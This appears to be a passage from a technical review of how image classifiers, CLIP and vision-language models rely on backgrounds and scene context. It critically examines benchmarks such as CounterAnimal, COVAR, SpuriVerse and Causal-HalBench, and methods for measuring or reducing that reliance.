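Segmentation models label every pixel, so their ability to find an object can be assessed separately from their ability to name it. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained such models on two equally large training sets from a version of Waterbirds. In one, each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. In the other, 95% of the birds appeared in their usual surroundings. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird type and background.

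With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the model trained on balanced data labeled 5.7% of the bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird and 2.6% as background. With the 95% correlation, these shares rose to 12.6% and 4.0%. Most of the added errors therefore came from confusing one kind of bird with another.

When the researchers replaced the background with a uniform colour, the model trained on the correlated data still confused the birds somewhat more often than the other model, so the scenery visible during the test did not cause all of these mistakes. This result fits the XOR model, in which an easy background feature slows learning of the object. Achara and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell land from water using only the features at the bird's pixels, even though the kind of bird gave no clue to the background in the balanced test, so information about the scene had evidently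 mixed with the features of the object.

The effect was weaker on COCO photographs of cats and dogs, where the animal was correlated with an indoor or outdoor scene. With the ResNet-50, the share of pixels labelled as the wrong animal rose from 8.4% to 11.6%, while the share of missed pixels stayed at about 11%. With a transformer encoder, the share labelled as the wrong animal rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%, and it fell under one alternative training objective. These photographs were not composites, so the weaker result may be the better guide to ordinary use.

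### Background sounds and the length of a feature vector

Sound recordings allow a similar test without cut edges, because two sounds can play at once. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) assembled 16,378 clips in which a sound such as a cough or a chainsaw plays over a quieter background such as rain. A model receives up to five labeled clips of each of five sounds and must label new clips. The new clips have either the same kinds of background as the labeled clips or different kinds.

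A standard method using CLAP, a large audio model, was right 95.3% of the time when the backgrounds matched and 87.0% when they changed. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that background sounds mainly changed the length of a clip's feature vector and left its direction largely intact. If so, a classifier that ignores length should be less affected by a change of background.

Their own results support this only for a small network. Replacing its ordinary classifier with one that compares only directions reduced the loss from changed backgrounds from 12.7 to 6.0 points, though accuracy on matched backgrounds also fell, from 75.8% to 65.2%. In a deeper network, the loss was 10.8 points with the ordinary classifier and 11.2 with the direction-only one, and with CLAP the losses were 8.5 and 8.7. The researchers acknowledge that background also affects direction in the deeper network, and the same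 may be true of CLAP. The best method, which lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the large models, labels all the new clips together and uses the similarities among them. Because it uses more information, its success is weak evidence of where the background is stored. In the networks the researchers examined layer by layer, changed backgrounds already reduced accuracy when clips were classified from the features of the first block.

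### Unseen, outvoted or lost in the final step

When a model misclassifies an object in the pasted pictures, it has most often failed to detect the object, judging by the top class of each patch. These no-detection errors make up two-thirds of ViT-B/16's errors and most of the errors added at greater distances between object and scene. The decline in recognition remains when researchers adjust for the difficulty of each cut-out, so difficult cut-outs don't fully explain it, and the scene must often interfere before many patches settle on the object's class. This is plausible because segmentation models mix scene and object features, though nobody has traced the interference in the pasted pictures.

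Found-but-lost errors make up between a tenth and a third of all errors in the five transformers. In networks that average their patches, these errors occur because other patches outweigh those showing the object, since the final step only averages. In networks that use a summary token, the errors could have the same cause or could come from a fault in how the last layer gathers information, and the existing measurements are not enough to distinguish the two. A separate fault in the final step is therefore the least supported of the three explanations.

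## Tests on natural photographs and what an accuracy drop proves

If an image has been pasted together or repainted, the edit itself may have misled the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting real photographs of the same kind of object in usual and unusual places. These photographs have no cut edges, and they show situations that could arise when the model is used. But the objects differ between the two settings, as with the cows in the pasture and on the beach. The test can therefore only compare average accuracy across two groups of photographs, which may differ in much more than the background.

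### Camera traps and ObjectNet

The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues was an early test of this kind, but its new sites differed in more than scenery, so a drop in accuracy there does not prove that the scenery was the cause. A drop after the background is removed can also have more than one cause. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) cropped camera-trap pictures to the animal and replaced the remaining background with grey, so that its classifiers could not learn from it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy animals, fell. The background may have held useful clues, but the program that traced the animals may also have cut off some of the diseased skin.

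ObjectNet (2019) was designed to break the link between objects and their usual settings. People photographed household objects at home, following instructions that varied the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 77.2% on ImageNet's own validation set and 36.6% on ObjectNet, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). That 41-point drop is twice the largest background gap on ImageNet-9. However, a chair lying on its side is harder to recognize in any room, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

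*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the existing photographs in each class by how strongly they showed a spurious cue, then compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. Across 89 models, the accuracy gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on the class and its photographs, and less on the model. This pattern could arise because the models share a shortcut, or because some photographs are hard for every model for another reason.

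### How CounterAnimal chose its photographs

The best-known natural test for CLIP is CounterAnimal, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They suspected that CLIP looked robust mainly because most existing tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built the new test in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. The animals' names came from ImageNet's list of classes.
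2. They removed photographs that were mislabeled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or too small.
3. They labeled each background by hand as one of 14 types, such as water, snow, grass or sky.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy went into the common set and the one with the lowest into the counter set.

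The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs. For polar bears, the CLIP model was right 97.6% of the time on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was right 87.8% of the time against the sky and 41.8% in trees. These are the average scores for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, each choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names:

| Model | Training data | Common | Counter | Drop |
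|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
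| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Larger CLIP models mostly lost less accuracy, and so did models trained on filtered data. More data of the same kind helped little. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures, lost 20.9 points, and one trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many, lost 20.0 points.

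Wang and colleagues also concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. The comparison favors the ImageNet models because the researchers deliberately used a CLIP model to select the photographs. The difference is also smaller between models with similar scores on the common set. VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, scored 73.4% there and lost 17.3 points, while three CLIP models with scores of about 73% lost between 16.5 and 20.9. Among models scoring about 85%, the ImageNet model in the table lost 10 points and the CLIP models lost 13 to 15.

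### Other explanations for the CounterAnimal drop

Picking the best and worst background for each animal produces a measured gap even when the background has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy on some animal is 60% on each of four backgrounds, with 130 photographs of each. By chance alone, the best and worst measured accuracies would differ by about 9 points on average, which is enough to pass the 5-point threshold. The model used to choose the photographs has the largest drop in the table, as this selection effect would produce. But a chance difference of about 9 points cannot account for a 30-point drop, and most of the drop also appears in models that were not used to choose the photographs.

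A drop that carries over to other models may still have a cause other than the background, because all the models are tested on the same photographs. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree has its wings folded and may be partly hidden by a branch. Flamingos also differ in pose between their common background, water, and their counter background, sky. If a vulture with folded wings is harder to recognize, every model will lose accuracy on the tree photographs, including one that ignores the background completely.

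Wang and colleagues got better evidence that CLIP can learn a background shortcut by controlling the correlation between object and background. They trained CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown against one particular background color 80% of the time. When the colors changed, models trained with CLIP's own matching objective did no better than models trained on labels in the ordinary way. So CLIP's objective offers no special protection, though the experiment did not measure how much of the accuracy drop on photographs of real animals comes from the scenery.

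Some later papers do not make this distinction. *SwordBench* (2026) treats the drop as proof that CLIP partly classifies by the background, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses CounterAnimal as a test of spurious background correlations.

### Tracing each error to a region

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out directly how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. Their method, cluster-based concept importance, estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to a label:

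1. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the patch tokens from CLIP's image encoder into seven groups of similar ones. One group might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. The method blocks attention to one group at a time, so that the summary token cannot take information from it, and measures how far the match between picture and label falls.
3. It divides each group's fall by the sum of all the falls, which gives the group's share of the importance.

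Suppose the match with "water ouzel", a small bird that lives by streams, is 0.30. Removing the water lowers it to 0.25, removing the bird lowers it to 0.28, and removing any other group makes no difference. The drops are 0.05 and 0.02, so the water gets 0.05/0.07, or 71%, of the importance and the bird gets 29%.

To classify an error, Agarwal and colleagues computed this map for CLIP's wrong label and used another program, GroundedSAM, to outline the object. They called the error background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the object, and foreground-driven otherwise. For foreground-driven errors, they gave GPT-4o the names of the correct and predicted classes and asked whether the two look alike. If they do, as with jaguar and cheetah, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

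On CounterAnimal, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the counter set, while fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% of errors overall. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 2.0% of the common photographs to 3.4% of the counter ones. This 1.4-point increase is less than a tenth of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

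CLIP can also fail for reasons unrelated to scenery or similar animals. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failure cases. Some involved misleading visual cues, and the others involved ambiguous names such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or writing inside the picture.

### COVAR and the effect of size

Because CounterAnimal varies many things at once, Agarwal and colleagues built their own test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, including a railway track, a desert, a living room and a crowded market. CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy was 23.78 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

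Some of the wrong labels match the background. CLIP labeled a barn spider on a beach "crab" and a small elephant on a railway track "freight car". For the 33 objects shown on railway tracks, its most frequent labels were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*. One of the objects was an electric locomotive, which accounts for some of these labels, but none was a bullet train or freight car.

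Agarwal and colleagues then altered the 33,000 pictures further, for example by turning them upside down or by painting more scenery around them, which makes the object smaller. The last column of the table multiplies the error rate by the background-driven share of errors, which gives a percentage of all pictures:

| Change, in addition to the new background | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
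|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| Upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller object lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but by this measure the background caused less than half of the loss from the new viewpoint. For smaller objects, accuracy fell by 27 points and background-driven errors rose by 18. This agrees with the log-odds sum, in which the background matters most when the object gives little evidence.

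The measure may exaggerate the effect of size, though. The supplement gives a maximum enlargement of eight times. If that refers to the width of the scene, the whole original photograph would be less than two patches wide on a map 14 patches wide. A map that coarse can easily extend into the background even when the model is using the object.

### A large drop with few background-driven errors

Accuracy on COVAR's pictures with changed backgrounds was almost 24 points lower than on the originals, and background-driven errors occurred in 7.5% of the changed pictures. Agarwal and colleagues found that 9.1% of errors on ImageNet as a whole were background-driven. If the same share applies to the original photographs, such errors already affected about 2% of them. The increase from about 2% to 7.5% would account for only a little over 5 of the 24 points, even though the researchers meant to change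 only the background.

The editing model may have damaged the objects. When 41 people rated how well the edits had preserved the object, the average was 4.86 out of 5. But people may recognize a lizard without noticing that its scales have changed, and those scales may be what distinguishes an alligator lizard from similar species. Such damage would produce the kind of fine-grained confusions that dominate the errors. Having Emu2 repaint each photograph's own scenery would help measure this damage.

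The heatmap can also miss errors that the background did cause. It explains why a picture matches one label, but an error depends on the difference between two labels. Suppose a photograph shows a jaguar in dry grass, and that the contributions of the cat and the grass simply add up:

| | Cheetah | Jaguar |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Grass | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11.0 | 10.5 |

The model outputs "cheetah". The map for "cheetah" assigns 10/11, or 91%, of the importance to the cat. The method would therefore classify the error as foreground-driven, and then as a fine-grained confusion because the two cats look alike. But without the grass, the model would have output "jaguar". A weak background clue is most likely to decide the label when the classes are similar, so some of the 60.4% may be context leakage. A map of the difference between the two totals would show the grass's effect,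 because the grass adds 0.7 more to "cheetah" than to "jaguar", while the cat adds 0.2 more to "jaguar".

The blocking step adds another uncertainty. The main paper describes blocking attention in every layer of the network, but the supplement says this happens only in the last layer. If the supplement is right, the patches on the object may already have taken in information about the scene, and the map would attribute that information to the object. Information about the object also spreads to the background patches, so the map can make the opposite error too.

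Because of these problems, the true share of background-driven errors on CounterAnimal is unknown and could well be several times the measured 6 or 7%. Still, Agarwal and colleagues have shown that the accuracy drop does not measure background reliance alone, since differences in pose, size and viewpoint can also lower accuracy.

### When a heatmap points at the background

Agarwal and colleagues have evidence that their maps mark regions that matter to CLIP. When they replaced pixels with noise, starting with those their method ranked highest, accuracy fell sooner than with any other method they tried. This is a fair test of the ranking, but it does not check how the method divides importance between object and background. On misclassified Waterbirds pictures, their method assigned an average of 16.4% of the importance to the background, while an older method, TextSpan, assigned 4.2%. Agarwal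 and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that their method is better at detecting reliance on the background. But nobody knows the correct percentage for real photographs. Because of this problem, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heatmaps on artificial pictures instead.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested whether attention to the background indicates a shortcut. They made computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Three datasets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and three others used random surroundings. They then used two common heatmap methods to measure how much of the importance for classification fell inside the sign.

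Kernel SHAP, which hides parts of the picture and measures the effect on the answer, assigned 65.9% of the importance to the sign when a ConvNeXt-Small network was trained on random surroundings, and 63.3% when it was trained on typical ones. So about a third of the importance lay outside the sign even when the surroundings had carried no information about the label during training. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal gradients, gave the reverse order, with 54.7% for random surroundings and 58.7% for typical ones.

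The set of signs affected the share on the sign more than the correlation did. For triangular signs, that share was 7.4 points higher when the network had learned only those signs than when it had learned all 82 kinds. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network that has to tell triangles from circles must compare the sign's edge with what lies behind it. However, the triangular set also had only 25 classes, which made the task easier in other ways. The extra attention to correlated surroundings barely reduced accuracy. On frontal signs with random surroundings, the network trained on typical surroundings scored 99.80%, compared with 99.83% for the network trained on random ones.

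*Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmaps also tend to highlight conspicuous structures, whether or not those are informative, so a map can look right without showing what the model used. For example, it would highlight a bright sign or a dark bird on pale sand even if the model were relying on something else.

A safer test is to change the suspected region and see whether the model's answer changes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to a background feature in photographs of loggerhead turtles. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and CLIP's fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. Because the turtles were the same before and after, these drops establish that the models are sensitive to the background in a way that CounterAnimal cannot. They do not show that a background pulls the answer toward another class, because noise may disrupt a network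 without resembling any other class's usual scenery.

### Crop photographs and chest X-rays

Farming offers some of the most striking figures for background reliance, and some of them need the same caution. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, summarize a test of four types of network on eight collections of plant photographs. After training on whole photographs, the networks had to classify enlarged squares of just 20 by 20 pixels, taken from the corners and the center. Most squares showed little or nothing of the plant in question. These are the results for five of the collections:

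| Collection | Classes | Uniform guessing | Accuracy on small squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50% | 85.6–92.4% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 51.3–55.0% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20% | 16.0–55.8% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 9.1–19.1% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% |

Uniform guessing is a poor baseline when some classes are much larger than others. More than half of the photographs in DeepWeeds show none of its eight weed species and share a single label. A network that always gave that label would score about 52%, which is within the reported range. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that unequal class sizes explain some, but not all, of the results.

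On PlantVillage, a collection of leaves photographed under controlled conditions, the apparent influence of the background depends heavily on the test. Dalal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on only eight background pixels per picture reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing, so the backgrounds evidently reveal a lot about the disease labels. But the networks trained on whole photographs scored no more than 19.1% on the small squares, so they may have learned much less from the background than they could have. The enlarged squares also look unlike anything in their training data, which could have lowered their scores.

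Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, trained a network on PlantVillage with a mixture of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds. The network scored 98.97% on original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. They calculate from the first and last figures that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaves. The calculation does not account for the 6.7% accuracy expected from guessing, and the black holes in the background pictures still showed the outlines of some leaves. Molhi and colleagues report these scores only for the network trained on the mixture, so readers cannot tell from them whether that training reduced its use of the background.

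Hospital scans are a clearer case because researchers have identified both the misleading information and why it predicts the label. In the pneumonia study from the introduction, networks could identify the hospital from a chest X-ray almost perfectly. Suppose two hospitals supply equally many scans, and 30% of the scans from the first show pneumonia but only 1% of those from the second. A model that recognized only the hospital would rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. It would do no better than guessing on scans from a third hospital, where every scan carries the same marks.

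## Models that answer questions about a scene

A vision-language model writes an answer to a question about a picture, whereas the classifiers described so far choose a name from a fixed list. Its image encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns the picture into tokens, and a language model generates the answer from these tokens and the question. Such a model can inherit CLIP's background errors, and its language model has also learned from text which things usually go together.

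Surroundings can mislead a model that answers questions about a scene in more ways than they can mislead a classifier. The model may report an absent object because such scenes usually contain one, an error called object hallucination. It may also answer that an object is absent because the object does not suit the scene, or misjudge a state or an action. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "rainy" because someone is holding an umbrella, although the picture shows sunlight.

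The three conditions for context leakage still apply, with the answer replacing the label, but it is harder to show that the context is irrelevant. Sand has no bearing on whether an animal is a cow, but an umbrella is normally decent evidence of rain. The umbrella becomes misleading only because the picture also contains better evidence.

### Objects that the scene suggests

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-5 both missing objects that were present and reporting objects that were absent. The model found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a large train, and it reported a sports ball on a baseball field where there was none.

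A hallucinated ball can be a reasonable guess. Suppose that 80% of photographs of baseball fields contain a ball, and that a model detects only half of these balls because they are tiny. Suppose also that it never detects a ball that isn't there. When it detects nothing, the probability that the picture contains a ball is still

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

so the best answer is "yes". For an object that the model detects 99% of the time, the probability would be only 0.04. Failing to see a small object is weak evidence that it is absent, and the scene then decides the answer. Tests that give no credit for "I can't tell" reward this kind of guessing.

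To measure the effect, Li and colleagues took 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a standard test of object hallucination, and changed the object each question asked about, while keeping the photographs and correct answers the same. For example, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture but fitted the scene less well. GPT-5's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed objects and false reports, fell from 100 to 61, and the scores of three smaller models fell from 96 or more to about 58.

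Visual difficulty may still explain some of the drop. The researchers rule it out because the photographs stayed the same, but the new questions were about different objects, some of which may have been harder to see. One new question was about a sheep in a picture that contained a cow, and the two animals look alike in any scene. The experiment changes the question but not the surroundings, so it cannot isolate the effect of the surroundings.

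The full test has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and its scores are higher. GPT-5 reached 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, reached 79.6. Here too, unusual objects tend to be small, because the researchers chose the objects for "yes" questions from the half that took up less of each picture. From that half, they kept the objects that GPT-5 judged unlikely from only the names of the larger objects. This may put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, since the researchers used its predictions to select questions that contradict them.

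### From 11,225 errors to 124 correlations

Nobody can list all the correlations in the billions of pictures and texts that train a large model. Yang and colleagues therefore started from a model's mistakes and built their test, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o selected 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain and suggested what the feature was. Two members of the team reviewed these cases, corrected the suggested features where necessary, and accepted 194.
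3. For each accepted case, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one that included the misleading feature and one that did not.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description. People checked the pictures and rewrote descriptions that had produced unfaithful ones.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question on both sets of pictures. The researchers kept a case if at least one model was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

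This left 124 correlations. Each comes with the original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature, which makes 1,364 questions.

About a third of the correlations in SpuriVerse involve objects that often occur together, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer that a walking person is skiing. Another 37% involve the most conspicuous thing in the picture. A model may say that someone sitting in a corner is jumping because a person in the center is jumping. SpuriVerse also includes some errors that are not context leakage, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, where the model misjudges the object itself.

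The paired pictures are less controlled than a background swap because the generator made each one from scratch, so the people, their poses and the layout can differ along with the feature. Each set has only ten pictures, so a gap of 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If the feature had no effect and every model had a 50% chance of being right on each picture, a given model would still show a gap that large about 13% of the time. At least one of three models would do so about 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Of the 194 cases, 64% passed, which is too many for chance alone to explain, but some may have passed by chance.

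### Scores below random guessing

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. These are the results for seven of them, with ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four sources:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
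| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original photographs was 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated pictures, the best model was right about half the time.

The low scores are partly a result of how the test was built. Every original photograph was chosen because GPT-4o got it wrong, so GPT-4o would have scored zero on these photographs if it had repeated its answers. Other models probably share many of its weaknesses, and the last step again selected cases in which a model did badly. The scores therefore do not estimate how often misleading surroundings cause errors in ordinary use. The 194 accepted cases were only 0.3% of the questions GPT-4o answered, although the selection may have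 missed many others.

The generated pictures give somewhat better evidence, because models that weren't used to select them also did poorly on them. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the misleading features, but their main results compare these pictures with ordinary questions, not with matching pictures that lack the feature. The difference of 33 to 52 points therefore includes the effect of anything else that makes the selected questions harder.

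The order of the answer options is another problem with SpuriVerse. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B is correct for more than 60% of the questions. Always choosing B would have beaten all 15 models. When they shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 37.5%, while Llama-3.2-11B's hardly changed.

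### Warnings and fine-tuning

A warning in the prompt improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues told three models that the picture might contain spurious features, and asked them to describe these features and then answer without using them. Accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2-11B, and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though no model was far above guessing. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most 2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step, without the warning, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs by 9 points but did not help the other two.

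Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small new dataset, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two models on about four-fifths of the correlations and tested them on the rest, so the test contained only correlations that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Each test had 25 original photographs, and the scores are averages over five random splits:

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, original photographs | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original photographs | Qwen, ordinary questions |
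|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant correlation and attending to the whole scene. They think the models lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions because they had partly relied on shortcuts to answer them. This is plausible, because the surroundings are usually good evidence.

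But the models may also have learned a new shortcut. Every generated picture in the training set contained a feature that suggested a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting whatever the scene most strongly suggested. That rule would work for unseen correlations in SpuriVerse but fail on ordinary questions, where the suggested answer is usually right. The models could also have learned to favor option B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on questions that are not in SpuriVerse, though most came from one of its four source tests. The model scored 50.2% on SpuriVerse with the options in their original order and 40.2% after shuffling.

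Always choosing B would not produce scores near 80%, so the models must have learned something more. To find out what, an experimenter could shuffle the options and test the models on the matching pictures that lack the misleading feature.

Ye and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by separating visual perception from reasoning. In their system, a language model that never receives the picture sends short questions to a vision-language model, such as how many people there are or what one of them is holding. The vision-language model is instructed to refuse questions that need interpretation. For one photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered that some men were assembling a building, apparently because of the scaffolding and their clothes. After querying what the men were doing, the divided system correctly answered that they were not assembling a building.

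With shuffled options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.4% on SpuriVerse when it reasoned step by step on its own. The divided system scored 46.3% before training and 53.8% after its language model was trained on 641 other questions. Training the ordinary model on the same questions lowered its score to 44.5%. Separating the two tasks seems to have made the training more useful, though it did not help by itself. The improvement was smaller with Llama-3.2-11B as the vision-language model, and the trained system reached 46.5%.

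### Replacing one object at a time

SpuriVerse generates whole new scenes, while Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, replace one object in a real photograph. They choose two objects that often appear together, such as a person and skis. They then use an image generator to replace the person with something that rarely appears with skis, such as a bear, leaving the skis in place. If a model found the skis before the swap but not afterwards, it may have relied on the person to recognize them.

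From 757 COCO photographs, the researchers made 1,387 edited pictures and 9,709 questions of the form "Is there a … in this image?" They use three measures:

- Contextual accuracy change (CAC) is accuracy on the remaining object, such as the skis, before the swap minus accuracy after it.
- Absent accuracy change (AAC) is accuracy after the swap minus accuracy before it, on questions about absent objects that often accompany the replaced one. It is positive if removing the person makes a model less likely to report things that usually appear with people.
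- Counterfactual hallucination rate (CHR) is the share of edited pictures in which the model denies that the new object, such as the bear, is there.

These are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | CAC | AAC | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 points | 0.3 points | 21.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 points | 10.2 points | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 points | 1.1 points | 6.8% |
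| GPT-4o | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 12.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 points | 7.1 points | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 27.3% |

The CAC values range only from 1.8 to 8.1 points, though Xu and colleagues call them high. The editing may account for part of these values, because the researchers enlarged the area to be repainted, which they acknowledge can damage neighboring objects. Repainting the person as another person would have measured this damage, much as the Mixed-Same pictures in ImageNet-9 measure the damage from pasting.

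AAC was 1.5 points or less for six of the nine models, but a low AAC does not mean that a model rarely hallucinates. GPT-4o, for example, still reported 7.5% of the absent objects after the swap. The swap measures the influence of a single object, not of the setting. The rest of the scene remains in place, so a ski slope can still lead a model to report ski equipment after the skier is gone.

CHR is hard to interpret because it has no baseline. It counts every failure to report the new object, whether the scene misled the model or the generated bear looked odd. It also depends on how readily a model answers "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about 97.6% of the absent objects in the unedited photographs but found only 70.0% of the remaining objects, so it leaned towards "no" even before the swap. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, and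 compare Qwen2.5-VL with the older LLaVA-NeXT. Only CHR supports this suggestion, as Qwen2.5-VL did better on both measures that compare answers before and after the swap.

Xu and colleagues also asked seven models to describe each picture briefly. On the edited pictures, 54.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions mentioned an object that was not there, compared with 44.1% over the whole set. The rate was also higher on the edited pictures for the other six models.

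### Unlearning links between objects and backgrounds

Unlearning is further training that makes chosen answers less likely. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to objects and their usual backgrounds. The method, PURGE, needs a retain set of examples on which the model should keep its answers and a forget set on which it should give them up. It minimizes

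total loss = retain loss + λ × forget loss

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting.

The researchers built the retain and forget sets in three ways. PURGE-D puts pictures of the object alone in the retain set and pictures of the background alone in the forget set. PURGE-H sorts examples by whether the model answered them correctly. PURGE-M puts "yes" answers in the retain set when the photograph contains the object but not a cue that often accompanies it, and in the forget set when it contains the cue but not the object.

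The most successful forget loss was proportional to

log[1 + (*P*/*P*₀)^β]

where *P* is the probability that the model now gives the unwanted answer, *P*₀ is the probability before unlearning, and β controls how sharply the penalty responds. Once *P* is far below *P*₀, the penalty is almost zero, so training stops pushing the answer down and is less likely to damage the rest of the model.

The researchers showed the models scenes without the object to see how often context alone produced a "yes". The original model reported the object in 56 to 65% of these scenes, and the versions after unlearning did so in 12 to 23%. In one of the three test sets, the researchers masked the object, and the outline of the mask may have revealed its shape. The results were similar where a generator had filled in the missing area.

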